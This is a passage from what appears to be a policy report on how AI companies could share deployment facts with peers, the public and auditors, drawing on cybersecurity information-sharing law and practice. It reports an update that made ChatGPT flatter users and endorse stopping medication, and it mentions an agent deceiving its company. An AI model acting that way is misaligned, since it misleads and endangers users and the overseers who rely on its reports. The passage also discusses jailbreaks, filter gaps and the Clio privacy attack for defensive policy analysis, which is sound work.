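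Project Zero's own figures also support this. Makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it reported to them in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018, and only one flaw in 2021 went past its deadline and grace period. But there was no comparison group, and the large companies that dominate the sample were also spending more on security, so they might have become faster anyway.

Faster patches also carry a risk, because attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied records of attacks on decoy computers. They found that when a maker patched a flaw that had not been public, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined, whereas attacks fell if the flaw was already public. So even a well-run disclosure creates a dangerous period for people who have not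 installed the patch, which is why Project Zero allows an extra 30 days.

AI may be making these intervals too long. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) quotes a letter from 35 business groups warning that advanced AI systems can now find and exploit flaws "at machine speed". If attackers can find the same flaw within days, keeping it secret for 90 days mainly hurts the users who could have protected themselves.

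For deployment facts, the most useful feature of disclosure deadlines is that information becomes public unless someone makes a case for delay, whereas an ordinary confidentiality agreement keeps it secret until someone makes a case for release. The Frontier Model Forum's provision for wider sharing after a period such as 12 months draws on this idea but leaves much more to discretion.

### Legal protection, and what happens when it lapses

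Companies also hold back information because they fear someone might later use it against them. Congress tried to reduce that fear with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that share threat information under the Act are protected from lawsuits over the sharing, including antitrust claims. Journalists and rivals cannot obtain the information through federal or state disclosure laws. In exchange, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, and the protections apply whether companies share with each other or with government.

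This safe harbour covers only "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. The Act does not specifically address AI, but its definition of indicators includes methods of defeating security controls, so a prompt that gets past a chatbot's filter might qualify. A report that fraudsters use the chatbot to write ordinary-looking emails probably would not.

The legal status of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has been unstable since its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025. A government funding bill revived it on November 12, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again on January 30, 2026. Four days later, Congress renewed it until the end of September and backdated the renewal to the first expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.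 Another short-term bill then extended it to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

Three days before that date, the House introduced another funding bill that would extend the Act. The bill would fund the government through March 19, 2027, Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill*. Without action by Congress, the Act would lapse again on December 11. Members of both parties and the Trump administration support a ten-year renewal, and the House put one in its version of the annual defence bill. The Senate did not, but the dispute has little to do with whether the Act works. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants the renewal to include restrictions on how the government deals with social media companies.

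The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protections matter. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the protections, companies might share less and the market for cybersecurity services to other companies might collapse. No such collapse seems to have happened. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

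That is one informed person's impression, and the lapses were a weak test. Congress had made its February renewal retroactive, so companies could reasonably expect it to do the same again. Companies that were already used to sharing and had signed agreements also had little reason to stop for a few weeks. The result suggests that legal protection matters more for starting a sharing arrangement than for continuing one, and AI companies are mostly still at the starting stage.

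Some industries have missed such protection when they lacked it. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security created a forum where companies and officials can discuss threats to critical infrastructure, replacing one it had dismantled 15 months earlier. The old forum shielded participants from liability, but the new charter does not. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the organization's chief security officer argues that legal exposure keeps companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

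### How well the sharing works

Automated Indicator Sharing is the best-documented system for sharing cybersecurity information and one of the most disappointing. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set it up in 2016 as a free service through which government bodies and companies exchange indicators of cyber threats between their computers in real time. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) reviewed it in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

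| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65% in four years, and DHS OIG criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit more. Almost all of the apparent recovery in the volume of indicators in 2024 came from one cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators available to all participants and 83% of those reserved for federal agencies. The volume had collapsed in 2022 because one federal participant that used to supply about nine million indicators had stopped. Both changes are therefore little evidence of whether companies in general had become more willing to share.

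The service costs about $1 million a month to run, and nobody has shown how many attacks it prevents. The participants whom the inspector general's staff interviewed found it useful. But only ten of the 135 participants they contacted replied, all of them private organisations, so satisfied users may well be overrepresented.

Poor quality is at least as serious a problem as falling participation. Seven federal inspectors general compared their agencies' experience in the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). They judged that sharing had improved overall, but one Treasury security team received warnings from CISA weeks or months after the attackers were active. The Commerce Department found that many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they still mattered. Energy officials described "information-sharing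 fatigue" among companies that received too many indicators.

Secrecy made some of these problems worse. Agencies often could not move indicators from classified systems to the unclassified systems that needed protection. When officials declassified a warning, they often removed the explanation that would have made it useful. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 after concluding that sharing them took more technology and staff than any likely success justified. A regulator or an AI company planning a highly restricted tier should expect the same problem, because the people cleared to read a warning may not be able to fix the filter.

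The joint report is more reassuring about misuse of the information. Officials at all seven agencies said they had shared no personal information in breach of the Act, and senior prosecutors generally could not recall using information shared under it as evidence. But legal protection alone evidently does not remove companies' fears, since Justice Department officials found that some companies still expected cooperation with law enforcement to bring regulatory or commercial trouble.

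Private and public sources outside the government's system have similar weaknesses. *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) examined about six million items of threat data that ten sources published in a common machine-readable format between 2014 and 2023. Web addresses generally arrived promptly, and about 72% appeared no later than they did on VirusTotal, a widely used scanning service. Signatures of malicious software arrived much more slowly. About 19% of the data on who was behind attacks contained errors, and only 0.09% of the indicator data included a rule for detecting an attack.

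In a June 2026 commentary, the Internet Governance Project concluded from the record of the government's system, Automated Indicator Sharing, that the Act had failed to increase sharing and that Congress should not revive it. It also called the antitrust obstacle a myth, because US competition authorities have long accepted properly designed exchanges of technical threat data. It proposed instead that makers and the people who find flaws in their products deal with each other directly, without a government clearinghouse. The criticism of Automated Indicator Sharing is well founded, but the Act also protects exchanges outside that system, including those in ISACs and between individual companies. Nobody publishes comparable figures for these exchanges, so the decline of one government service does not show whether the Act as a whole has worked.

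### Why members take more than they give

Economists had predicted some of these difficulties. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing information on computer systems security*, modelled firms that could each save money on security by learning from the others. Every firm did better if all of them shared, but each did better still by receiving reports and contributing none. A sharing body that gives firms no incentive to contribute would therefore tend to receive too little information.

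Suppose that writing up an attack takes a bank 3 hours of staff time and saves each of 20 other banks 1 hour. The industry saves 17 hours overall, but the bank that wrote the report loses 3, and it would receive the other banks' reports even if it wrote none.

Rivalry does not necessarily discourage sharing. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) used a different model and found that sharing is more valuable in industries whose firms sell close substitutes, and that sharing and spending on security reinforce each other. This is somewhat encouraging for AI companies, whose chatbots are close substitutes. However, both results come from mathematical models, and good measurements of free-riding in real ISACs are scarce because ISACs keep their contribution records private. The dominance of one contributor in the government's system fits the prediction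 of free-riding, but it could also mean that most participants had few indicators worth sending.

One remedy is a reciprocity rule like the one in the Kolt proposal. The Cyber Threat Alliance comes close by requiring each member to supply a minimum amount of intelligence. FS-ISAC uses a gentler incentive, requiring a record of sharing only from members who want a seat on the committee that sets the industry's threat level.

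Requiring a minimum number of submissions can lead members to share a lot of information of little value, particularly when they can meet the minimum automatically. FS-ISAC guards against this by not counting publicly available information unless the member can link it to something that happened at the firm. An AI scheme would need a similar test, because otherwise a lab could meet its quota with trivial jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and withhold important ones.

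### A suspected leak at Microsoft

Since 2008, Microsoft has used its Microsoft Active Protections Program to tell selected security vendors about flaws in its products shortly before releasing patches. The vendors can then update their own products to block attacks from the day the patches come out. The programme had roughly 100 members in 2025, when it came under suspicion.

That July, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, to break into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft released its first patches on July 8 but later dated the earliest attempted attacks to July 7. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, a member of the programme, told reporters that Microsoft had briefed members in stages on June 24, July 3 and July 7. He thought a leak from one of the members was the most likely explanation for the early attacks, and Bloomberg reported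 that Microsoft was investigating whether there had been a leak.

The evidence for a leak is circumstantial. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so other people knew there was a flaw to find. The first patches were incomplete, and attackers could get round them until Microsoft issued better ones later in the month. Even if a member did leak the details, the faulty patches may have caused more of the damage.

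Microsoft changed the programme anyway. In August it stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members would receive only a written description, when the patch became public. In 2012 Microsoft had expelled a Chinese member for leaking details of a Windows flaw, but this time it restricted a whole class of members without showing that any of them had broken the rules.

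The change points to a gap in the four tests that Kolt and colleagues set for government recipients. A company could pass those tests and still have a legal duty to hand over whatever it learns. No label or contract can override such a duty, so a sender has to ask about it before sharing. The chance of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. By the earlier arithmetic, it would reach about 63% with 100 recipients who each carry a 1% risk.

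### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of what ISACs exchange would do little harm if it leaked. The address of a fake login page lets a bank block the page without showing criminals how to build one. If the address leaks, the worst likely result is that the fraudsters notice and move to a new one. Banks can therefore send such indicators to thousands of firms under labels that nobody enforces.

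Unlike an ordinary indicator, a warning about a jailbreak contains the attack, because the prompt a lab needs to test its filter is the same text a fraudster would paste into a chatbot. In this respect, it is more like the sample code in Microsoft's programme. If labs shared jailbreaks in the loose, high-volume style of an ISAC, perhaps through the AI-ISAC that the US government has planned, they would be taking a larger risk than banks do. They could share details of a fraud ring's accounts or web addresses much more freely.

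Disclosure deadlines are hard to apply to AI because they depend on a fix that removes the danger, as a software patch usually does. Blocking a prompt doesn't remove the ability it exposed. If a model can guide someone through a difficult step in making a pathogen and its weights are already on the internet, the details will be as dangerous on day 90 as they were on day 1, so publishing them automatically would be reckless.

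Part of the practice could still work despite this objection. A scheme could set a deadline for disclosing that a safeguard failed and whether the company has fixed it, while keeping the technique that defeated it restricted for as long as it works. Project Zero's one-week announcements already separate these two kinds of information. For the technique, the deadline could trigger a review instead of publication.

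Somebody outside the company would have to enforce that deadline. Project Zero can put pressure on a software maker because it found the flaw and can publish the details itself. When a deployed AI system fails, the company that discovers the failure is usually the one that has to fix it, so it can postpone its own deadline without anyone else knowing there was one. An auditor or regulator who learned of the failure early could enforce the deadline, but voluntary sharing between labs probably could not, since each lab would have its own failures to keep quiet.

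This reflects a broader difference in who is reporting. FS-ISAC's members are mostly victims reporting what criminals did to them. An AI company is sometimes a victim too, for example when a rival uses its model's answers to train a copy, which Daniel would like an updated Act to cover. But in many of the most important cases, the company built the system that caused or assisted the harm, and the victims are outside the sharing group. A bank's customers generally benefit when it reports an attack candidly, whereas an AI company's report that its own agent deceived it is also evidence about whether the company was careful enough.

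The case for excluding regulators from information sharing is therefore weaker for AI. The case for copying the 2015 Act's protections unchanged is also weaker, because they could shield the company responsible for a danger as well as the companies exposed to it. A narrower safe harbour could protect companies for sharing information while leaving the responsible company liable for the underlying harm.

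American cybersecurity law also combines voluntary sharing with compulsory reporting. In 2022 Congress passed a separate law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. The Congressional Research Service describes the two laws as working together, with the voluntary one aimed mainly at preventing incidents and the compulsory one at learning from past ones.

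## What should the public be told about how AI is used?

Under American cybersecurity law, information mostly passes between companies and government agencies. AI companies disclose more to the public. Some laws now require them to publish certain documents, but most public information about how people use chatbots comes from studies the companies chose to run and release.

### What companies publish about use

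Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised conversations from the previous November. The questions covered the skills involved, the task's complexity, how much freedom Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal use. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from a single week in February. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that this sample contained one million conversations from the chat product and the API, through which other software uses the model.

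For the June edition, Anthropic replaced weekly samples with continuous sampling of each day's conversations, which is how it detected the surge in tax questions. It also classified what each conversation produced. About 17% produced explanations, 15% documents or reports, and 11% guidance. The main text gives shares of conversations but not the total number.

The June edition also linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 users. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their job. These are the views of committed users rather than workers in general. Around 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

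OpenAI's main study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. They used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, so no person read the messages. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total in a year. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up only about 4%.

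Comparing this 73% with the 35% to 50% of Claude conversations that Anthropic classes as personal doesn't establish that Claude is more of a work tool, though it may be. The figures cover different periods and products, and Anthropic counts coursework separately from personal use. Companies have no common standard for sorting conversations, so each company's figures are more useful for following its own product over time than for comparing products.

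Some newer studies look at narrower groups. In November 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 207,049 sessions of research use, 33.7% of which involved data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic has also published an estimate by Wilmers and colleagues that even its non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents wrote. This estimate is useful to the public because it suggests how closely staff can supervise their agents.

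### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

Anthropic does much of this analysis with a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Suppose a man asks Claude to help him answer a debt collector's letter, and mentions his name, his employer and his divorce.

1. Claude reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to omit private details, so the answer might be "help replying to a debt collector".
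2. Another model turns that answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Similar answers get similar numbers, which lets an algorithm sort them into clusters. The man's conversation joins others about debt letters.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Counting accounts matters because one person might have a hundred conversations about the same debt.
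4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
6. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a broad category and work down.

Analysts who use Clio for research see only the clusters. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the clusters, using a definition broad enough to include facts about a 15-person business or a village of 100. In another test, on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

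The minimum group size hides rare uses from the public statistics. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster that is too small. With that minimum and a sample of 250,000 conversations, an activity would need to occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to form a cluster of its own. Anthropic merges some small clusters, which keeps their conversations in the data but makes their subject less clear. A single person seeking help with a terrible crime would not be visible. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimums and lets authorised staff trace results to accounts, so the company can see rare misuse that its public statistics cannot show.

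Minimum sizes also don't fully protect privacy. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations where 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium. Even if the company suppresses the figure for high frustration, anyone can work out that it was one conversation. This is harmless unless a reader can connect that conversation to a person.

Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, showed that a determined attacker might be able to use Clio's summaries to learn what a particular person had said. They planted chats among invented medical conversations in a local copy of Clio. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The success rate fell in larger datasets, but when the attack produced an answer, it was nearly always right.

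Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, and an attacker's planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling and pass human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data Anthropic released in August 2026, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. But an attack on a chosen person is unlikely to work when the sample is a small part of all traffic, because the target's own conversation would also have to be in the sample. The experiment is still a good reason to set larger minimum group sizes for anything published, and Anthropic already plans to raise its minimums substantially.

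### What the public gains from publication

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that how people use AI models, and what effects this has, are among the topics developers disclose least about. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the index added new questions and companies. The index also gives companies credit for disclosing information without establishing that it is correct.

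Bommasani and colleagues argue that greater transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust, and help consumers make better decisions. The benefit to consumers is probably the weakest argument for publishing usage statistics. Someone choosing a chatbot for medical questions gains little from knowing that many others use it for the same purpose. Knowing how often the chatbot gives bad advice would help more, but companies publish much less about that.

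The benefit to research is better established. According to Anthropic, a Stanford group in the 2026 pilot found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. The finding depends on Claude's judgement of which tasks are consequential, but Anthropic released the aggregate data, so other researchers can examine the categories.

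Publication also makes it easier to hold a company to account, since people can compare its promises with what happened. That comparison requires facts the company might prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic's agreements with its research partners let them publish inconvenient findings, and under its privacy rules, an unflattering result does not count as a privacy harm. A company that publishes only its own studies can avoid unflattering findings by not studying the topics likely to produce them.

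### Describing misuse without teaching it

Companies publish some of the inconvenient facts in threat reports, which describe people they caught misusing their models. These reports typically cover who the attackers seem to have been, what they wanted, how much the AI helped and what the company did about it. OpenAI has published them since 2024. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic also published a report on an espionage campaign that year.

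System cards, the documents that developers release with new models, are a poorer source of facts about deployment because they mostly describe how a model works and how it performed in tests before release.

Threat reports could lead other criminals to imitate the cases they describe. A reasonable response may be to do what Anthropic did with the pilot data, which was to redact or remove clusters that explained how users got around its safeguards. It still shared most of the clusters that described people breaking its rules, first with the researchers and then with the public. For all reasons combined, it altered or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters it reviewed in each study. Those figures exclude one set of Oxford results, which Anthropic dropped because a badly worded question had probably made them misleading.

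A company can usually publish the purpose of the misuse, its rough scale, the harm it caused and the company's response, while withholding prompts and methods of evasion. Most fraud and extortion is familiar enough that criminals learn little when a report names it. But an unusual purpose can give people ideas, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, so plans for biological weapons may need a vaguer description.

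It is less clear how much the public should be told about weaknesses in safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues disclosed in 2024 that Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of conversations in one cluster of unrestricted role-play. Those facts could help someone evade the filters, though the likely harm was small and other safeguards might still have stopped the model from answering. Publishing the same detail about a filter for pathogen instructions would be much harder to justify than reporting only that the filter had failed.

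Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse occurs but poor evidence of how common it is, because the company chooses which cases to include and can only choose from those it detected. If one report describes ten cases and the next describes five, it could be that misuse fell, that detection got worse or that the company had less space.

### What outsiders record

Public incident databases include cases that companies missed or would rather not discuss. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions and organises them into incidents, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news reports from around the world. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, excluding deliberate misuse. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators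 and lawsuits revealed the rest.

That figure shows how much of the public record depends on outsiders, but it does not mean companies miss 95% of their failures. Problems that a company finds and fixes quietly usually don't reach a public database. Mumtaz and colleagues also relied partly on automated keyword searches, which could overlook monitoring that a news story did not mention.

News coverage also distorts these databases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They tend to miss harms that are slow or spread across many people. For example, dozens of articles may cover a chatbot's role in one death, but there may be none about a chatbot that gives a million people slightly worse advice.

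The number of entries in an incident database can be a very poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that these described two instances of harm in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about a statistic OpenAI had released and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

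Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that anyone who has a bad experience with a particular AI system could report it to an administrator, who would combine the reports, look for patterns and act when a pattern met agreed conditions. The administrator might be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The United States already collects reports of possible vaccine side effects in a similar way, but Dai and colleagues knew of no such public system for AI in mainstream use.

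They use an OpenAI update from April 2025 to show why such reports could help. The update made ChatGPT too agreeable, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem before release, and it withdrew the update about a week later. The complaints reached the company without a formal reporting system because the examples were alarming or funny enough to spread.

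News of a less striking fault might not spread. Dai and colleagues give the example of a medical note-taking tool that tends to make mistakes when patients must take a drug on a schedule. One doctor would correct the note and move on, but 40 similar reports would reveal the pattern.

Formal reporting would have biases too. People who are confident, angry or comfortable with technology would probably report more often, and a campaign could flood the system. The most serious gap is that people cannot report a problem they do not know about. Rejected loan applicants, for example, cannot report discrimination by an algorithm if they have no reason to suspect it. Reports are therefore best for discovering problems, and measuring those problems still requires the company's own data.

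### Why counts need totals

Raw figures can mislead people, as companies sometimes object. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the number of recorded incidents depends on how willing people are to report them, how widely people use the system, and how often its use causes harm. A rising count could reflect an increase in any of these.

Their self-harm study shows the difference a denominator makes. They started with OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT conversations about suicide and assumed that other chatbots were similar. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

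The rates are probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses in especially challenging conversations. The trend is also uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates, they put only a 59% probability on use having grown while harm per use fell. OpenAI and its rivals could largely settle the question by publishing totals and rates measured the same way each year.

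The objection is therefore a reason to publish more. A company that publishes a count of incidents should also give the rough number of relevant conversations, explain how it found the incidents and say whether it has changed its definition of an incident. Readers need both the rate and the total, because a product can become safer per use and still harm more people.

Anthropic warns that two Clio runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so cluster sizes are a poor measure of how common a behaviour is. Cluster descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. Ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one. Anthropic recommends measuring frequency by sorting conversations into fixed categories, and using clusters to understand what each category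 contains.

Denominators are less useful for measuring deliberate misuse, because attackers do not disclose what they are doing and many failed attempts go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. A company can reasonably publish how many accounts it banned for misuse and how it detected them, but it should not present a change in that number as a change in the amount of crime.

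### What a rival could learn

Totals, especially when broken down by industry, are also among the figures companies have the most commercial reason to withhold. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that even their list of common uses could hurt Anthropic commercially, but published it because they thought the public interest outweighed that risk.

Anthropic has since gone much further with its public Economic Index, which lets anyone explore usage across every US state and hundreds of occupations. The company evidently considers the risk acceptable, although it may also gain attention and goodwill that a less prominent firm would not. Shares are also easier to publish than totals, because a rival who knows that 15% of conversations produce documents still does not know how many documents that is.

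Companies could avoid most of the remaining risk of publishing usage figures by rounding them and waiting a few months. A company could report, three months after a quarter ends, that people had between 10 and 20 million conversations about health in that quarter. Readers could then judge the number of incidents against the amount of use, and a rival's sales team would gain little. Figures for individual customers should stay private, and so should breakdowns narrow enough for readers to guess the customer. There is little reason to keep a national or industry-wide figure secret once it is several months old.

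### The cost to small companies

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups and so has a financial interest in lighter rules, objects that disclosure rules favour big companies. Perault argues in *AI Model Facts*, a post for the firm, that a large company can spread the cost of compliance across a big legal team, while a startup must take people away from building its product. Penalties for mistakes make this worse, because a company has to spend money checking every statement. He expects the market to become more concentrated as a result.

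The argument about fixed costs is sound, but it is weaker for usage statistics than for long risk assessments. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Staff time would cost far more, and Anthropic found its pilot with outside researchers slow and demanding. But much of that work came from designing three new studies and reviewing their results. A small company could count conversations in a few fixed categories without doing that work.

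Perault also argues that many disclosure rules would violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Courts have generally allowed the government to require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. He cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California laws, one requiring companies to assess risks to children and the other requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content. On this reasoning, a rule requiring companies to disclose how many users they have would probably survive a legal challenge. A rule requiring them to count misuse would be more open to challenge, because a company must first decide what to call misuse, much as a social media company decides what to call hate speech.

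His alternative is a short fact sheet for each model. It could include the release date, knowledge cutoff, supported languages, company headquarters location, a link to the terms of service and the results of standard tests. The sheet would be easy to produce and useful to some customers, but it would leave out deployment facts such as how many people use the model, what they use it for and whether it has harmed anyone.

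Perault would require the sheet only from companies that train base models, because a startup building on another company's model may not know how that company trained it. That reasoning does not apply to usage, because downstream developers such as Duolingo hold data on their own users. Exempting them all would leave some widely used products out of the public record.

A threshold based on the number of users, which Bommasani and colleagues mention as one option, would protect small firms better. A rule that applied only to companies with more than, for example, ten million monthly users would exempt nearly every startup, and a company that size could afford to publish a few rounded totals each quarter.

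## What do auditors and vetted researchers need to see that the public does not?

Readers of published totals have to trust the company that did the counting. Suppose a company reports 12 million conversations about health and 40 harmful answers. A reader cannot tell whether it searched all 12 million conversations or only the ones users complained about. An auditor or vetted researcher could find out by reading the search instructions and rerunning the search on a sample. But publishing the instructions and the sample would expose private conversations and show attackers what the company misses.

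### How structured access developed

In his 2022 paper "Structured Access", Toby Shevlane proposed that developers let people use powerful AI systems without releasing the software. OpenAI already did this with GPT-3, a text generator that customers could query over the internet but could not download. This arrangement lets the developer refuse some uses, watch for abuse and cut off customers.

An interface built for customers often doesn't suit researchers. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what access outside researchers need and proposed a separate research interface. Most customers don't mind if a company quietly updates its model, but a researcher cannot repeat an experiment on a version that no longer exists. Some studies also require altering the model or seeing the probabilities it gives to each possible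 next word.

Stephen Casper and colleagues went further in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, so even a thousand tests may miss a prompt that causes a failure. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the model's internal calculations, use them to find failures more efficiently, and retrain the model to see what its safeguards hide. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the company's documents, code, data, deployment details and internal test results.

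All three works are mainly about access to models, but their reasoning also applies to records of how people use them. A company can keep its logs on its own machines and run approved questions for outsiders, which is roughly how Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR worked. This protects users well, but the researchers depend on the company's automated classifiers and need to know when those classifiers change. If a company redefines "harmful" in June, an increase in harmful use recorded in July may be due only to the new definition.

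The argument against black-box access is, if anything, stronger for logs than for models. An auditor who can only query a log can count the conversations a filter flagged, but somebody has to read a sample of those it let through to find out how many it should have flagged.

| Material | What an auditor could check with it | Main reason not to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Whether the company miscounts or overlooks misuse | Users' private conversations |
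| Incident files | When staff noticed a problem, and whether the public account is accurate | Victims' names and attackers' methods |
| Detailed safeguard statistics | Which kinds of request get past the filters, and how often | Attackers would learn where to try |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedures | Staff would speak less freely |

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public can safely know this now that the gap is closed. But auditors or vetted researchers would need to search the chats to establish whether any contractor took advantage of the gap. To learn why it lasted eleven months, they would need to read the internal files and talk to the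 staff responsible.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for this kind of access. It calls for outside auditors to verify companies' claims about safety and security, and to compare companies' practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some of its authors work for organizations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the idea. Others come from universities and policy institutes.

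One auditing plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors see more at higher levels, so they take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Non-public information | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
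| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews with several teams | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
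| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice; full access for several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

In the fraud ring case, an AAL-1 auditor could try similar prompts on the current filter and read the company's statement that it had fixed the problem. At AAL-2, the auditor could also read the incident file, ask staff why nobody acted on the alerts, and confirm that the filter under test was the one protecting customers. An AAL-3 auditor would still have access when the next filter failed. AAL-4 covers the possibility that the company is actively cheating, for example by running a hidden version of the system without the filter.

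Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 is probably too low a minimum for deployment facts. Their table lists information on previous incidents only from AAL-2 upwards, and an AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an auditor can find dangerous abilities in a model but learns little about what has happened since people started using it.

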